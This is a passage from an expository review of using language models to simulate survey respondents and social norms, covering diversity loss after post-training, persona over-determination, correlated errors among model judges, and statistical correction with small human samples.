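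The Think model's answers to story prompts used more varied wording than the base model's but were more alike in meaning, with the distance in meaning between answers falling from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who counted distinct words and phrases would conclude that the simulated writers had become more diverse. On a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the task closest to a silicon sample, Think lost 78% of its variety.

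Some of that variety was worth losing because it came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked the answers on six tasks with verifiable results. On one set of programming problems, less than a tenth of the lost variety was among correct answers, and the rest came from eliminating wrong ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss was among correct answers. A survey question about values has no correct answer to check against, so some of a base model's variety there could be confusion that nobody can identify. The study also didn't compare the models with people, so it shows how far they moved from their base model but not whether they moved away from human answers.

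A filter could still have an indirect influence. The two models that wrote Think's examples were also trained on filtered text, and their developers presumably used their own filters. An artefact of one developer's filter could therefore reach another developer's assistant through the example answers used to train it. In a comparison of Olmo's base and post-trained versions, this would look like an effect of post-training.

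### A taste for familiar text

Preference training may narrow a model even if it works perfectly, because of what annotators like. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favour familiar text, as research in psychology would predict, and report finding this *typicality bias* in collections of human preferences. According to a summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), annotators tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

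The mathematics shows why a slight preference can matter. Preference training usually rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving too far from where it started. If the starting model gives answer *y* the probability *p(y)*, the best solution is

$$p^*(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where *r* is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that all answers are equally good, but annotators add a bonus of *α* ln *p(y)* for familiarity. Then

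$$p^*(y) \propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

This is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + *α*/*β*). When *α* equals *β*, the temperature is 0.5. If a base model compares time to a river in half of its answers and uses each of five other metaphors in a tenth, the trained model uses the river in 83% of its answers, even if no annotator dislikes the other metaphors.

Typicality bias also means that a difference between base and post-trained models could involve the filter, because the filter affects which text is familiar to the model. In the worked example of selection, people wrote 30% of their documents in a formal register, and a filter raised this share to 63%. The next table applies the formula with *α* equal to *β*. In one column the annotators favour text that is familiar to the model, and in the other they favour text that is common in people's unfiltered writing.

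| | Base model, formal | Post-trained, familiar to the model | Post-trained, familiar to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30% | 16% | 16% |
| Filter | 63% | 75% | 42% |

Post-training widens the filter's effect from 33 percentage points to 59 in the first case and narrows it to 27 in the second. Post-training makes both filtered models differ from their base model, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on what counts as familiar.

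The last column may describe human annotators better, because they have read more than the filtered corpus. The middle column is more plausible for a simulated annotator, which learned what is familiar from a corpus. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a study by Wataoka and colleagues (2024) in which models that seemed to prefer their own writing in fact preferred any text they found easy to predict. The 2026 paper reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes its preferences as a judge. If so, a simulated annotator's preference for predictable text comes mostly from pretraining, where a filter could have influenced it.

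But a preference for typical text isn't always a bias. The same paper points out that text to which a model assigns very low probability is often defective. An annotator who rejects it may be objecting to incoherence.

### Models that are too varied

Models do not always vary too little. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, which they call the *collision probability*:

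$$C = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

If people split 60% to 40% on a question, two people picked at random agree 52% of the time. If a model splits 90% to 10%, two of its answers agree 82% of the time, so the collision ratio is about 1.6. Unlike with the variance ratio, a value above 1 means the simulated people are too alike.

They tested four small post-trained models on three long-running surveys, using demographic groups as personas. For three of the models, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey. For the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, it was between 0.99 and 1.10, about the same as for real people. The clear cases of too much variety came from tasks other than surveys. When the models wrote Python programs, both Qwen models produced more varied solutions than human programmers, while both models from Google's Gemma family produced less varied ones. Very small models trained on artificial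 languages could also produce too much or too little variety.

Post-training therefore does not always produce too little variety. But a ratio of 1 does not mean the model's answers match people's, since a model that splits 40% to 60% where people split 60% to 40% has the same collision probability. Before any training on survey data, the median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.318 for every combination of model and survey, including those with Qwen3.5-2B.

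The three uniform models also recovered quickly. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers or more, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey, so pretraining hadn't left the uniform models unable to give varied answers. The filter could still have caused the uniformity, because new training data can correct a problem from any source.

### Answers that follow the persona too closely

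A model's answers can also vary plenty overall but depend far too much on the persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* calls this *over-determination* and found it in both post-trained models. In units of the human variance, the variation explained by the persona was 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.192 for the real people.

The published figures imply that Gemini's total variance was roughly 0.89 times the human variance, so someone who checked only the overall spread would see little wrong. But its variance among people with the same profile was only about a third of the human level. For GPT-5-mini, total variance was about 0.64 times the human level, and variance within a profile was about a fifth. Repeating the questions added variation equal to only 12% of the missing individual differences.

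The models relied on a few items in the profile, particularly the person's values. Values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation for Gemini and about 70% for GPT-5-mini, compared with about a third for humans. When the researchers removed the most influential item for a question, the next item became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions. Removing the top three items roughly halved the variation that the persona explained.

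The researcher's prompt could thus create some of the sameness, whatever the corpus contained. But the base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues gave one-line personas did the opposite and made groups too similar. This suggests that a persona has such a strong effect only after post-training, although the much shorter personas may also explain the difference. *Answering the persona, not the person* tested no base models, and it says that its results don't establish post-training as the cause. Giving the same long profiles to a base model and its post-trained version would help settle whether it is.

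### An experiment with four models

All of these studies compare models whose training text went through the same filter. The missing experiment is to train one model with a quality filter and one without. Researchers would learn more from it if they tested each model before and after post-training, giving all four versions the same survey and writing task.

The table shows several patterns the results could follow, using invented variance ratios for the survey. A ratio of 1 means that simulated people vary as much as real ones.

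| Base, no filter | Base, filter | Post-trained, no filter | Post-trained, filter | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Post-training causes the sameness, and the filter has no effect. |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | The filter narrows the base model, but post-training hides the difference. |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Both contribute, and the filter's effect survives post-training. |
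| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | The filter's effect appears only after post-training. |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | The cause is something all four share, such as the crawl or the personas. |

The existing comparisons include only the second and fourth columns, which aren't enough to distinguish the first row from the fourth, or the second from the third. Li and colleagues found something like the fourth row when they added 4chan posts to a corpus, which made the base model more toxic and the post-trained model less so. The fourth row could also appear if the base models had learned different opinions but were both too bad at answering surveys to show the difference. For the writing task, the share of formal posts could replace the variance ratio, and the table on typicality bias shows two of the possible outcomes.

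Researchers have already run parts of this experiment, but to find better training data rather than to test simulated people. *Spokes* (2026) trained models with a billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, choosing the text at random in one condition and with FineWeb-Edu's quality classifier in another. Both conditions drew on corpora that had already been through other filters, so even the random sample was filtered text. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on Romanian web text with and without an educational filter. The filtered text gave better benchmark scores, but the model had already completed its original pretraining.

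Filtering does affect a base model. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, models trained on quality-filtered web text were significantly worse at predicting computer code than models trained on text selected for diversity, apparently because the filter had kept less code. Filtering might also make models worse at predicting forum posts for the same reason.

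A filter might keep only a tenth of a crawl, so the unfiltered base model should train on a random sample with the same number of tokens as the filtered text. Both corpora should probably have spam and menus removed in the same way, so that they differ only in the quality filter. Otherwise the unfiltered model might do badly just because it trained on so many menus, although *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found pretraining surprisingly resilient to low-quality text. The post-training examples should be identical and preferably written by people, since examples written by another developer's model could carry the effects of that developer's filter. Each model should also answer with and without a persona, to show whether a prompt can undo the filter's effect. Training several copies of each model would show how much two models differ by chance.

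Small models are bad at answering surveys, but the experiment doesn't require them to. Researchers could measure how well each base model predicts text written by real people, separately for forum discussions, news reports and personal blogs. If the filtered model is worse at predicting forum posts and better at predicting news, the filter has changed what the model learned about how people write. If the two models predict forum posts and news equally well, the filter hypothesis fails at its second link, at least for register and at that scale.

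## When is a simulation evidence about human norms?

Researchers need to know which conclusions simulated answers can support, whatever causes the errors in them. Many of these conclusions are about norms, which are shared expectations about behaviour, such as the expectation that people won't answer the phone at a funeral.

### Three kinds of norm

A *descriptive norm* is what people in a group usually do, and an *injunctive norm* is what they approve of. The two can differ, as when most drivers on a road speed even though most of them disapprove of it. Because language models learn partly from edited text, simulations can also reproduce that text's *house norms*, the habits that editors enforce and corpus filters let through.

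One such habit is avoiding "I" in an argument. People often say "I think", but many teachers and style guides advise against it, and an editor may shorten "I think the parking charge is unfair" to "The parking charge is unfair". Suppose people write 700 informal arguments and 300 formal ones, and "I" appears in 80% of the informal arguments and 20% of the formal ones, or 62% overall. If a filter keeps 10% of the informal arguments and 40% of the formal ones, the share containing "I" falls to 42%. A model that matched the filtered text exactly would write most of its arguments without "I", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that most people avoid the word.

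The researcher might also ask simulated people whether "I" belongs in an argument. People who don't mind the word rarely write about it, so most of the text on the subject is advice against it, and the simulated people may repeat that advice. The two results would seem to confirm each other, even though both reflect the preferences of teachers and editors. The researcher would need private messages or recorded speech to find out what people do, and a survey of real people to find out what they approve of.

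Filtering of training text may be only a minor cause of language models leaving out "I". The rebuilt GPT-3 filter gave only slightly lower scores to articles with first- or second-person pronouns, whereas AI assistants removed about half of the pronouns when they revised student essays.

A model's simulation of what people do (a descriptive norm) may also partly reflect what they ought to do (an injunctive norm). *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) describes asking a model for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and a sample value. Across 36 such topics, the sample was on the same side of the average as the ideal 24 times, compared with 18 expected by chance. This is weak evidence (p = 0.033, apparently from a one-sided test).

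### Americans' ratings of 555 scenarios

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for simulating norms. The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked four models to estimate the average rating for each scenario, and compared how far the models' estimates and each participant's ratings were from those averages.

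| Model | Average error (points) | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

These figures use whole-number ratings, like those the participants gave. With decimals, GPT-4.5 was closer to the averages than any participant was. The design extends a 1974 study, so the models might have seen published ratings of similar scenarios, but they seem unlikely to have memorised averages for most of the 555 scenarios.

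The result is good evidence that these models can estimate an injunctive norm in the United States, but not that they answer as Americans do. A typical participant is, by definition, closer to the average than about half of the others, so a model that simulated one perfectly would score about 50%. A score of 98.7% means the model's answers are very unlike any ordinary person's.

Individual differences cancel out in an average, which makes it easier to predict. The ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points (calculated from the median standard error of 0.32 and roughly 40 ratings per scenario). If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person is about 1.6 points from the average, so a model can make fairly large errors and still be closer to the average than that person. In an extreme case, half of the participants rate a scenario 3 and the other half rate it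 7. A model that answers 5 is then closer to the average than any participant, even though no participant chose 5.

The tasks also differed because the participants gave their own judgements and the models estimated the group's. Strimling and colleagues accept this but argue that the comparison is fair, because a rating of appropriateness is mainly a person's estimate of a shared standard. Their argument seems right for someone who has misjudged what others think. But a participant who knows that many people object to kissing at the movies may still give it an 8 because she sees nothing wrong with it, and her distance from the average then reflects disagreement rather than error. Haggstrom (2025), who praises the study in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, points out that it measures performance by closeness to the average human judgement.

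### Mistakes the models share

All four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies, with estimates from 6.11 to 7.53 compared with a human average of 4.57. They underestimated the acceptability of mumbling at the movies, with estimates from 1.04 to 1.92 compared with 4.00. Three models' estimates for reading in church were far too low, perhaps because they reflected reading a novel, while participants had a hymn book in mind. Some mistakes were specific to one model. For example, GPT-4.5's estimate for waving to a friend in one's own room was 4.7 points too low, while the other models' estimates were within about a point of the human average.

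Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films exaggerate romance in cinemas and leave out how it annoys the people in the next row. If so, the corpus would misrepresent the norm even without filtering, because of what people choose to write about.

Across all the scenarios, the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged 0.49. When one model overestimated a scenario, the others tended to as well.

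### What agreement among models is worth

If ten models agree that people avoid "I" in arguments, it is tempting to treat them as ten witnesses. Suppose each model's error has variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error of *n* models is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)r\big).$$

With *m* independent models it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent witnesses that the *n* models are worth:

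$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

For ten models whose errors correlate at 0.8, *m* is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more models hardly helps, because *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation between errors | Ten models are worth | Upper limit for any number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

By this formula, the four models in the 555-scenario study are worth about 1.6.

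Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent judges nine models from seven developers were equivalent to. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Human annotators also make correlated errors, but their equivalent number of independent judges was higher, between 4.0 and 5.8.

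Other studies have found similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were worth about two independent votes on similar tasks, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten were worth 3.5. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were worth about 2.6, but the panel still did better than any single judge, so a redundant panel can still be useful. A correlation of 0.8 is higher than the average correlation in any of these studies.

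Similar training text is a plausible cause of the shared errors, since the political stances of different developers' corpora correlated at 0.96 on average. But models also share post-training methods, and are sometimes trained on example answers written by the same third model. Difficult items could also make every judge fail at once. However, Kohli found that differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges on the main dataset. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, model family, prompt style and the random seed used in training didn't explain the shared errors either.

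The formula can also make agreement look more informative than it is, because a correlation ignores any error that is the same on every item. If every model were one point too strict about everything, the formula would give the same result. House norms could cause this kind of error if editors' preferences shift all the models in one direction.

Using one model to check another has a related problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake, and so overrates models less accurate than itself. If a researcher used one model to assess the realism of another's simulated people, it could rate errors that both models make as realistic.

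### Why success on one task doesn't carry over

Researchers often show that a simulation matches human results on one task and then use it on another for which they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues argue that a match on the first task doesn't justify the second use. Their largest example is a study by Cui and colleagues (2025), who simulated 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans.

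If the same model reached both figures, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence about people, because it would appear about as often when humans showed no effect as when they did. Too little variation in the simulated answers makes such false positives more likely. If the answers have a quarter of the human variance, the standard error is half as large, and the same difference between two conditions gives a test statistic twice as large. Some of the human studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect a real one, but this seems unlikely to explain such a high rate of significant simulated results.

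Simulations are also worse at *interactions*, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) puts GPT-4's success rate in this research at 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which covers media experiments, the rates were 76% for main effects and 27% for interactions. Interactions are hard to replicate with humans too, but the weakness matters here because norms consist largely of interactions. For example, shouting is acceptable at a football game but not in church.

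Hullman and colleagues, drawing on Ludwig and colleagues (2025), give two conditions under which simulated answers could replace human ones. First, the model's training text must not have included the test scenarios, or its accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy elsewhere. Second, the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Suppose supporters of one party donate $20 on average and supporters of the other donate $24. A model's estimate is $1 too low for the first group and $1 too high for the second. If the groups are the same size, the average error is zero, but the estimated gap between them is $6 instead of $4. To rule out such errors, the researcher would need the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

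Small changes of wording can also break a match. According to Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, an earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's. They reworded 30 of these scenarios to change the meaning while keeping most of the words. Three examples, with negative ratings for immoral acts, show the effect:

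| Change | Human average | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly "neighbor" → "mosquito" can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may interpret scenarios more accurately. Still, the example shows that a correlation of 0.95 on familiar scenarios doesn't establish how a model will respond to unfamiliar ones.

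Members of the team behind the 555 scenarios later tested more closely whether this success carries over to other societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used 150 scenarios that more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society. The differences they predicted between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. For a typical scenario, the correlation between predicted and real averages across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. Models of the kind that predicted American averages so well were therefore poor at predicting which societies are stricter about a given behavior.

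The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity. All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than the participants did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The witness formula misses this kind of shared strictness. The human samples were not representative (about 70% of participants were students), but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

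Defenders of simulation can point to a study of 70 social science experiments, cited in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), in which simulated and human effects correlated at 0.85 for published experiments and 0.90 for unpublished ones, which the model can't have memorised. This is probably the best answer to the charge of leakage. But a high correlation only means that the model ranks larger effects above smaller ones, and Hullman and colleagues note that the simulated effects were too large. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) takes a newer approach, training a model on 63 studies from Cui and colleagues' collection and testing it on others held back from training. Success would support using such a model on similar studies, though less clearly on a new kind of question.

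### How much follows from the wording?

A simulation can match survey data without any information about people, because questions with similar meanings get similar answers. Someone who agrees that self-driving cars would be fun will probably also agree that riding in one would be enjoyable. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, measured how well this similarity alone can predict answers. They gave three models some of a person's survey answers and had them predict the rest.

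The models were compared with a much simpler method, which turns each possible answer into a sentence and picks the one closest in meaning, according to an embedding model, to something the person has already said. The comparison used two surveys, one on automated cars (500 people, 22 questions) and one on light electric vehicles (426 people, 21 questions).

On the survey about automated cars, the language models always beat the simple method. On the other survey, they were no better at predicting individual answers when only 20% of the answers were known. Two of the three models beat the simple method with half of the answers known, and only one did with 80% known. With 20% known, the simple method preserved the relationships between questions slightly better, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for the language models.

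The data on automated cars are public, while those on light electric vehicles have never been online. The models may therefore have seen the automated-car survey, or many like it, in training. Two surveys about vehicles are too few to show how common the problem is, but a match with human data is weak support for a simulation until somebody has checked how well wording alone would predict the same data. Strimling and colleagues' study has no comparable baseline. One could be built by predicting each rating from how acceptable the behaviour usually is and how permissive the situation usually is. Comparing the models with it would show how much they had learned about particular combinations, such as reading in church.

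### Hypotheses and well-documented averages

Simulation is easiest to justify when researchers use its results only to decide what to study next. Stanford University (2025) describes researchers using simulated people to test assumptions, run pilot studies and estimate sample sizes. If a simulated pilot suggests a false hypothesis, the human study that follows can reject it. A critic could object that simulations will steer researchers toward ideas already common in text. Defenders can answer that researchers' own guesses have the same weakness, and that simulations are cheap enough to try many more of them.

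Using simulated answers to estimate sample size can lead a researcher to recruit too few people. The number of people a study needs is proportional to the variance of the answers divided by the square of the effect size. If simulated answers have 60% of the human variance, as in the Baltimore survey, and the simulated effect is 1.5 times the real one, the researcher will recruit about a quarter of the people the study needs.

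The other well-supported use is estimating averages for populations and subjects that people have written about extensively, such as American manners. The 555 scenarios support this use directly. Its defenders can fairly argue that an error of under one point on a ten-point scale is good enough for many purposes, and that asking one or two colleagues would be less accurate. The inference is weaker for societies with less text and for situations too new to have been written about much.

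### Ranges, minorities and ordinary writing

An average doesn't show the range of conduct people will accept, and simulated respondents are a poor guide to that range because they vary too little, at least within groups. Models also mispredict how people react to a norm violation. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that open models overpredicted observers' anger by up to 27%. Defenders of simulation suggest asking a model for the whole distribution instead of simulating individuals, which often works better. But post-trained models do this worst on the questions that divide people most, where the range matters.

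Minority norms are even harder to simulate. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which a model answering as a member of a group sounded more like outsiders' idea of the group than like its members. In the simulations by Cui and colleagues, success on main effects fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Eriksson and colleagues compared Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. There is so little human data on hard-to-survey groups that nobody can tell how rough a simulated estimate is, which weakens the usual defence that a rough estimate is better than none. Researchers who can reach even a small sample of the group can use it to correct the simulated answers statistically.

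House norms are most damaging when the question is how people ordinarily write. If simulated people avoid "I", write in complete sentences and never swear, a researcher can't tell from the simulation alone whether real people do the same. Base models and models fine-tuned on real posts come much closer to human style, but a researcher who has collected enough real posts to fine-tune a model can learn how people write by reading those posts.

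## How can human data expose and correct the artefact?

A researcher can use answers from real people to find errors in a simulation and correct some of them without knowing the cause. These methods work the same way whether the errors come from a corpus filter, post-training or the persona prompt, so they can't show that a filter caused them.

### Choosing a quantity and a sample

The researcher should first write down which quantity the study needs, such as an average, the gap between two groups, or how often people write "I". A researcher who decides afterwards may report whichever quantity the simulation happened to match.

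The next step is to put the same questions, in the same wording and order, to real people from the population of interest. Ideally, the researcher bases each simulated respondent on one of these people and compares the answers person by person. The number of people needed depends on what is being measured. With 400 people, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points for the average answer to a yes-or-no question, but about 5 for the gap between two halves of the sample, so measuring a gap as precisely as an average takes about four times as many people.

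### A baseline that ignores the person

Suppose residents give their parks an average rating of 8 out of 10 and the new parking charges an average of 3. A program that predicts these averages for every resident will usually be close, and it will correctly predict that people prefer the parks, but its predictions contain no information about how individual residents differ.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared simulations from four earlier projects with this kind of baseline, which they call the item mean and which predicts the other participants' average answer to each question. To measure how well a simulation distinguishes people, they also subtracted each question's human average from both the human and the simulated answers, then squared the correlation between the remainders.

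| Simulation | Accuracy (out of 100) | Accuracy of the item mean | Variation between people explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' digital twins | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Digital twins in the Twin-2K-500 survey | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| A model fine-tuned on 170 experiments, tested on 40 others | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
| Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 respondents | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

The item mean was more accurate every time. Twin-2K-500 compared its twins with people's ability to reproduce their own earlier answers. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of that test, the twins reach 89.0% of the human level and the item mean reaches 92.6%. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents. Only six applied a simulation and checked it against each participant's answers to several questions, and none reported the item mean as a baseline.

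People's answers are partly random, which limits how well any simulation can predict them. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation between people was stable. Their simulated twins explained 5.3% of the variation, or about 9% of the most a simulation could explain. Most of the stable variation came from how a particular person reacts to a particular question, rather than from a general tendency to give high or low answers. The twins captured about a tenth of these reactions, while people's own earlier answers captured 58%.

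The item mean is arguably an unfair baseline, because nobody can calculate it without first asking people the question. For a new question, a simulation may still be the best available guess. The preregistered Baltimore study supports this. Its simulated respondents' ranking of new questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.71 with the human ranking, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two statistical baselines that Bafna and colleagues built from the previous year's answers. For 44 questions that residents answered in both years, however, the earlier human averages predicted the later ranking almost perfectly (0.98), so a simulation of a repeated question would find it very hard to beat last year's results.

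### New questions and new respondents

A simulation can also look better than it is when the test questions are too similar to the ones in the prompt. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open models a person's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 Taiwanese election survey, along with some demographics. The models predicted that person's answers to 14 other questions, on topics such as trust in political parties.

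The best language model was right 52.1% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing and 5.5 points above the 46.6% baseline of always choosing the most common answer. The weakest model beat that baseline by 1 point. The prompt included the population's distribution of answers to each question, so a model could have picked the most common answer without using anything about the person. A random forest, a standard statistical method, learned from about 960 other respondents and was right 58.3% of the time, 11.7 points above the baseline.

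The random forest's predictions were too uniform, with an average standard deviation 0.72 times the human one, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 times for the three language models. A random forest has no pretraining corpus, so a corpus filter can't have made its predictions too alike. Ku and colleagues suggest that predicting individuals from limited information loses some variety, whatever the method.

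An apparent success can disappear when a model is tested on new respondents and new studies. Ahn and colleagues tested two versions of the model fine-tuned on 170 experiments. The version trained simply to reproduce human answers explained 7.6% of the variation between people in the experiments it had trained on, about five times as much as an ordinary small model. In the 40 other experiments, which had different participants, it explained only 0.7%, less than the ordinary model's 1.8%.

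### Correcting an average with 400 people

If a simulation's average is wrong, the researcher can use a small human sample to measure the error, then subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general version of this method that makes no assumptions about the model supplying the predictions.

Suppose 10,000 simulated people answer whether they support a rent cap, and 62% say yes. The researcher also asks 400 real people, chosen at random from the same population, and simulates each of them. Of these 400, 48% say yes, while 60% of their simulated counterparts do. The corrected estimate is the simulated average plus the average difference between human and model:

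$$0.62 + (0.48 - 0.60) = 0.50.$$

The sum can also be written as 0.48 + (0.62 − 0.60). This starts from the human average and adds 0.02, because simulated support is slightly lower among the 400 people than in the population as a whole. If the model overstated support by a further 10 points for everybody, both simulated figures would rise by the same amount and the estimate would stay at 0.50.

The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. If *h* is a human answer and *m* the simulated answer for the same person, the standard error with *n* people and *N* simulated answers is

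$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h-m)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{N}}.$$

If the variance of the differences is 0.16, the standard error is about 0.021, compared with 0.025 for the 400 people alone. If the variance is 0.39, the standard error is about 0.032, and the researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulation. With yes-or-no answers, a variance of 0.16 means that the model gives the wrong answer for about 17% of people, and a variance of 0.39 means about 40%.

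A weighted version avoids the harm. It multiplies every simulated answer by a number λ:

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar m_N + (\bar h_n - \lambda\,\bar m_n).$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the full correction, and λ = 0 gives the human average alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the researcher can choose the value that minimizes the variance. The table shows the standard errors for the rent cap and the number of people needed for the same precision without a simulation.

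| Method | Variance of differences 0.16 | Variance of differences 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people, no simulation | 0.025 (400 people) | 0.025 (400 people) |
| Full correction | 0.021 (about 590 people) | 0.032 (about 250 people) |
| Best weight | 0.019 (about 710 people) | 0.024 (about 417 people) |

Human and simulated answers correlate at about 0.67 in the first column and 0.20 in the second. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people they simulated, so the second column is closer to what current simulations offer. There, 10,000 simulated answers improve precision about as much as surveying 17 more people. Adding more hardly helps, because the proportional reduction in variance is at most the square of the correlation, or 4%.

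### The correction on real data

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested both versions on three questions, one about how much people had eaten in a day and two from Pew surveys. They used four models and 100 human answers per question. Respondents simulated from demographic profiles alone missed the human average by 56%. The full correction cut the error to 11%, but it lost as much precision as discarding 32 of the 100 human answers would. The weighted version cut the error to 4% and added as much precision as about four more human answers would. The largest gain for any method and question was 14%.

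The gains can be this small even when a simulation reproduces a well-known result. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined 12 experiments in which participants saw one of two versions of a task. In an experiment on how a choice is framed, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for the humans and 0.94 for their digital twins. But within each version of the task, the correlation between human and simulated answers was only 0.003. The twins reproduced the average effect but provided no information about who was above or below average, which is the only information that can make the correction more precise.

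The twins were most useful in an experiment where they got the direction of the effect wrong. Their correlation with the humans there was 0.26, which is equivalent to adding at most about 7% more participants. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028, which would reduce the number of participants needed by less than one in a thousand.

A correction based on a small human sample also carries over that sample's chance errors. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, simulated a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of claims about COVID-19 from 1 to 4, and used the answers of 74 of them for corrections. On false claims, the true average was 2.04. Four prompting methods gave averages from 1.77 to 2.06, and after the correction all four gave 2.11 or 2.12. The correction made the worst method more accurate but the others less accurate. The 74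 people were presumably a little more credulous than the rest, and the correction pulled every estimate toward their answers.

### What the correction leaves unchanged

Angelopoulos and colleagues' method also covers quantiles and regression coefficients, so a researcher could use it to correct a median or a gap between groups. Each estimate needs its own correction, and the simulated answers themselves remain unchanged.

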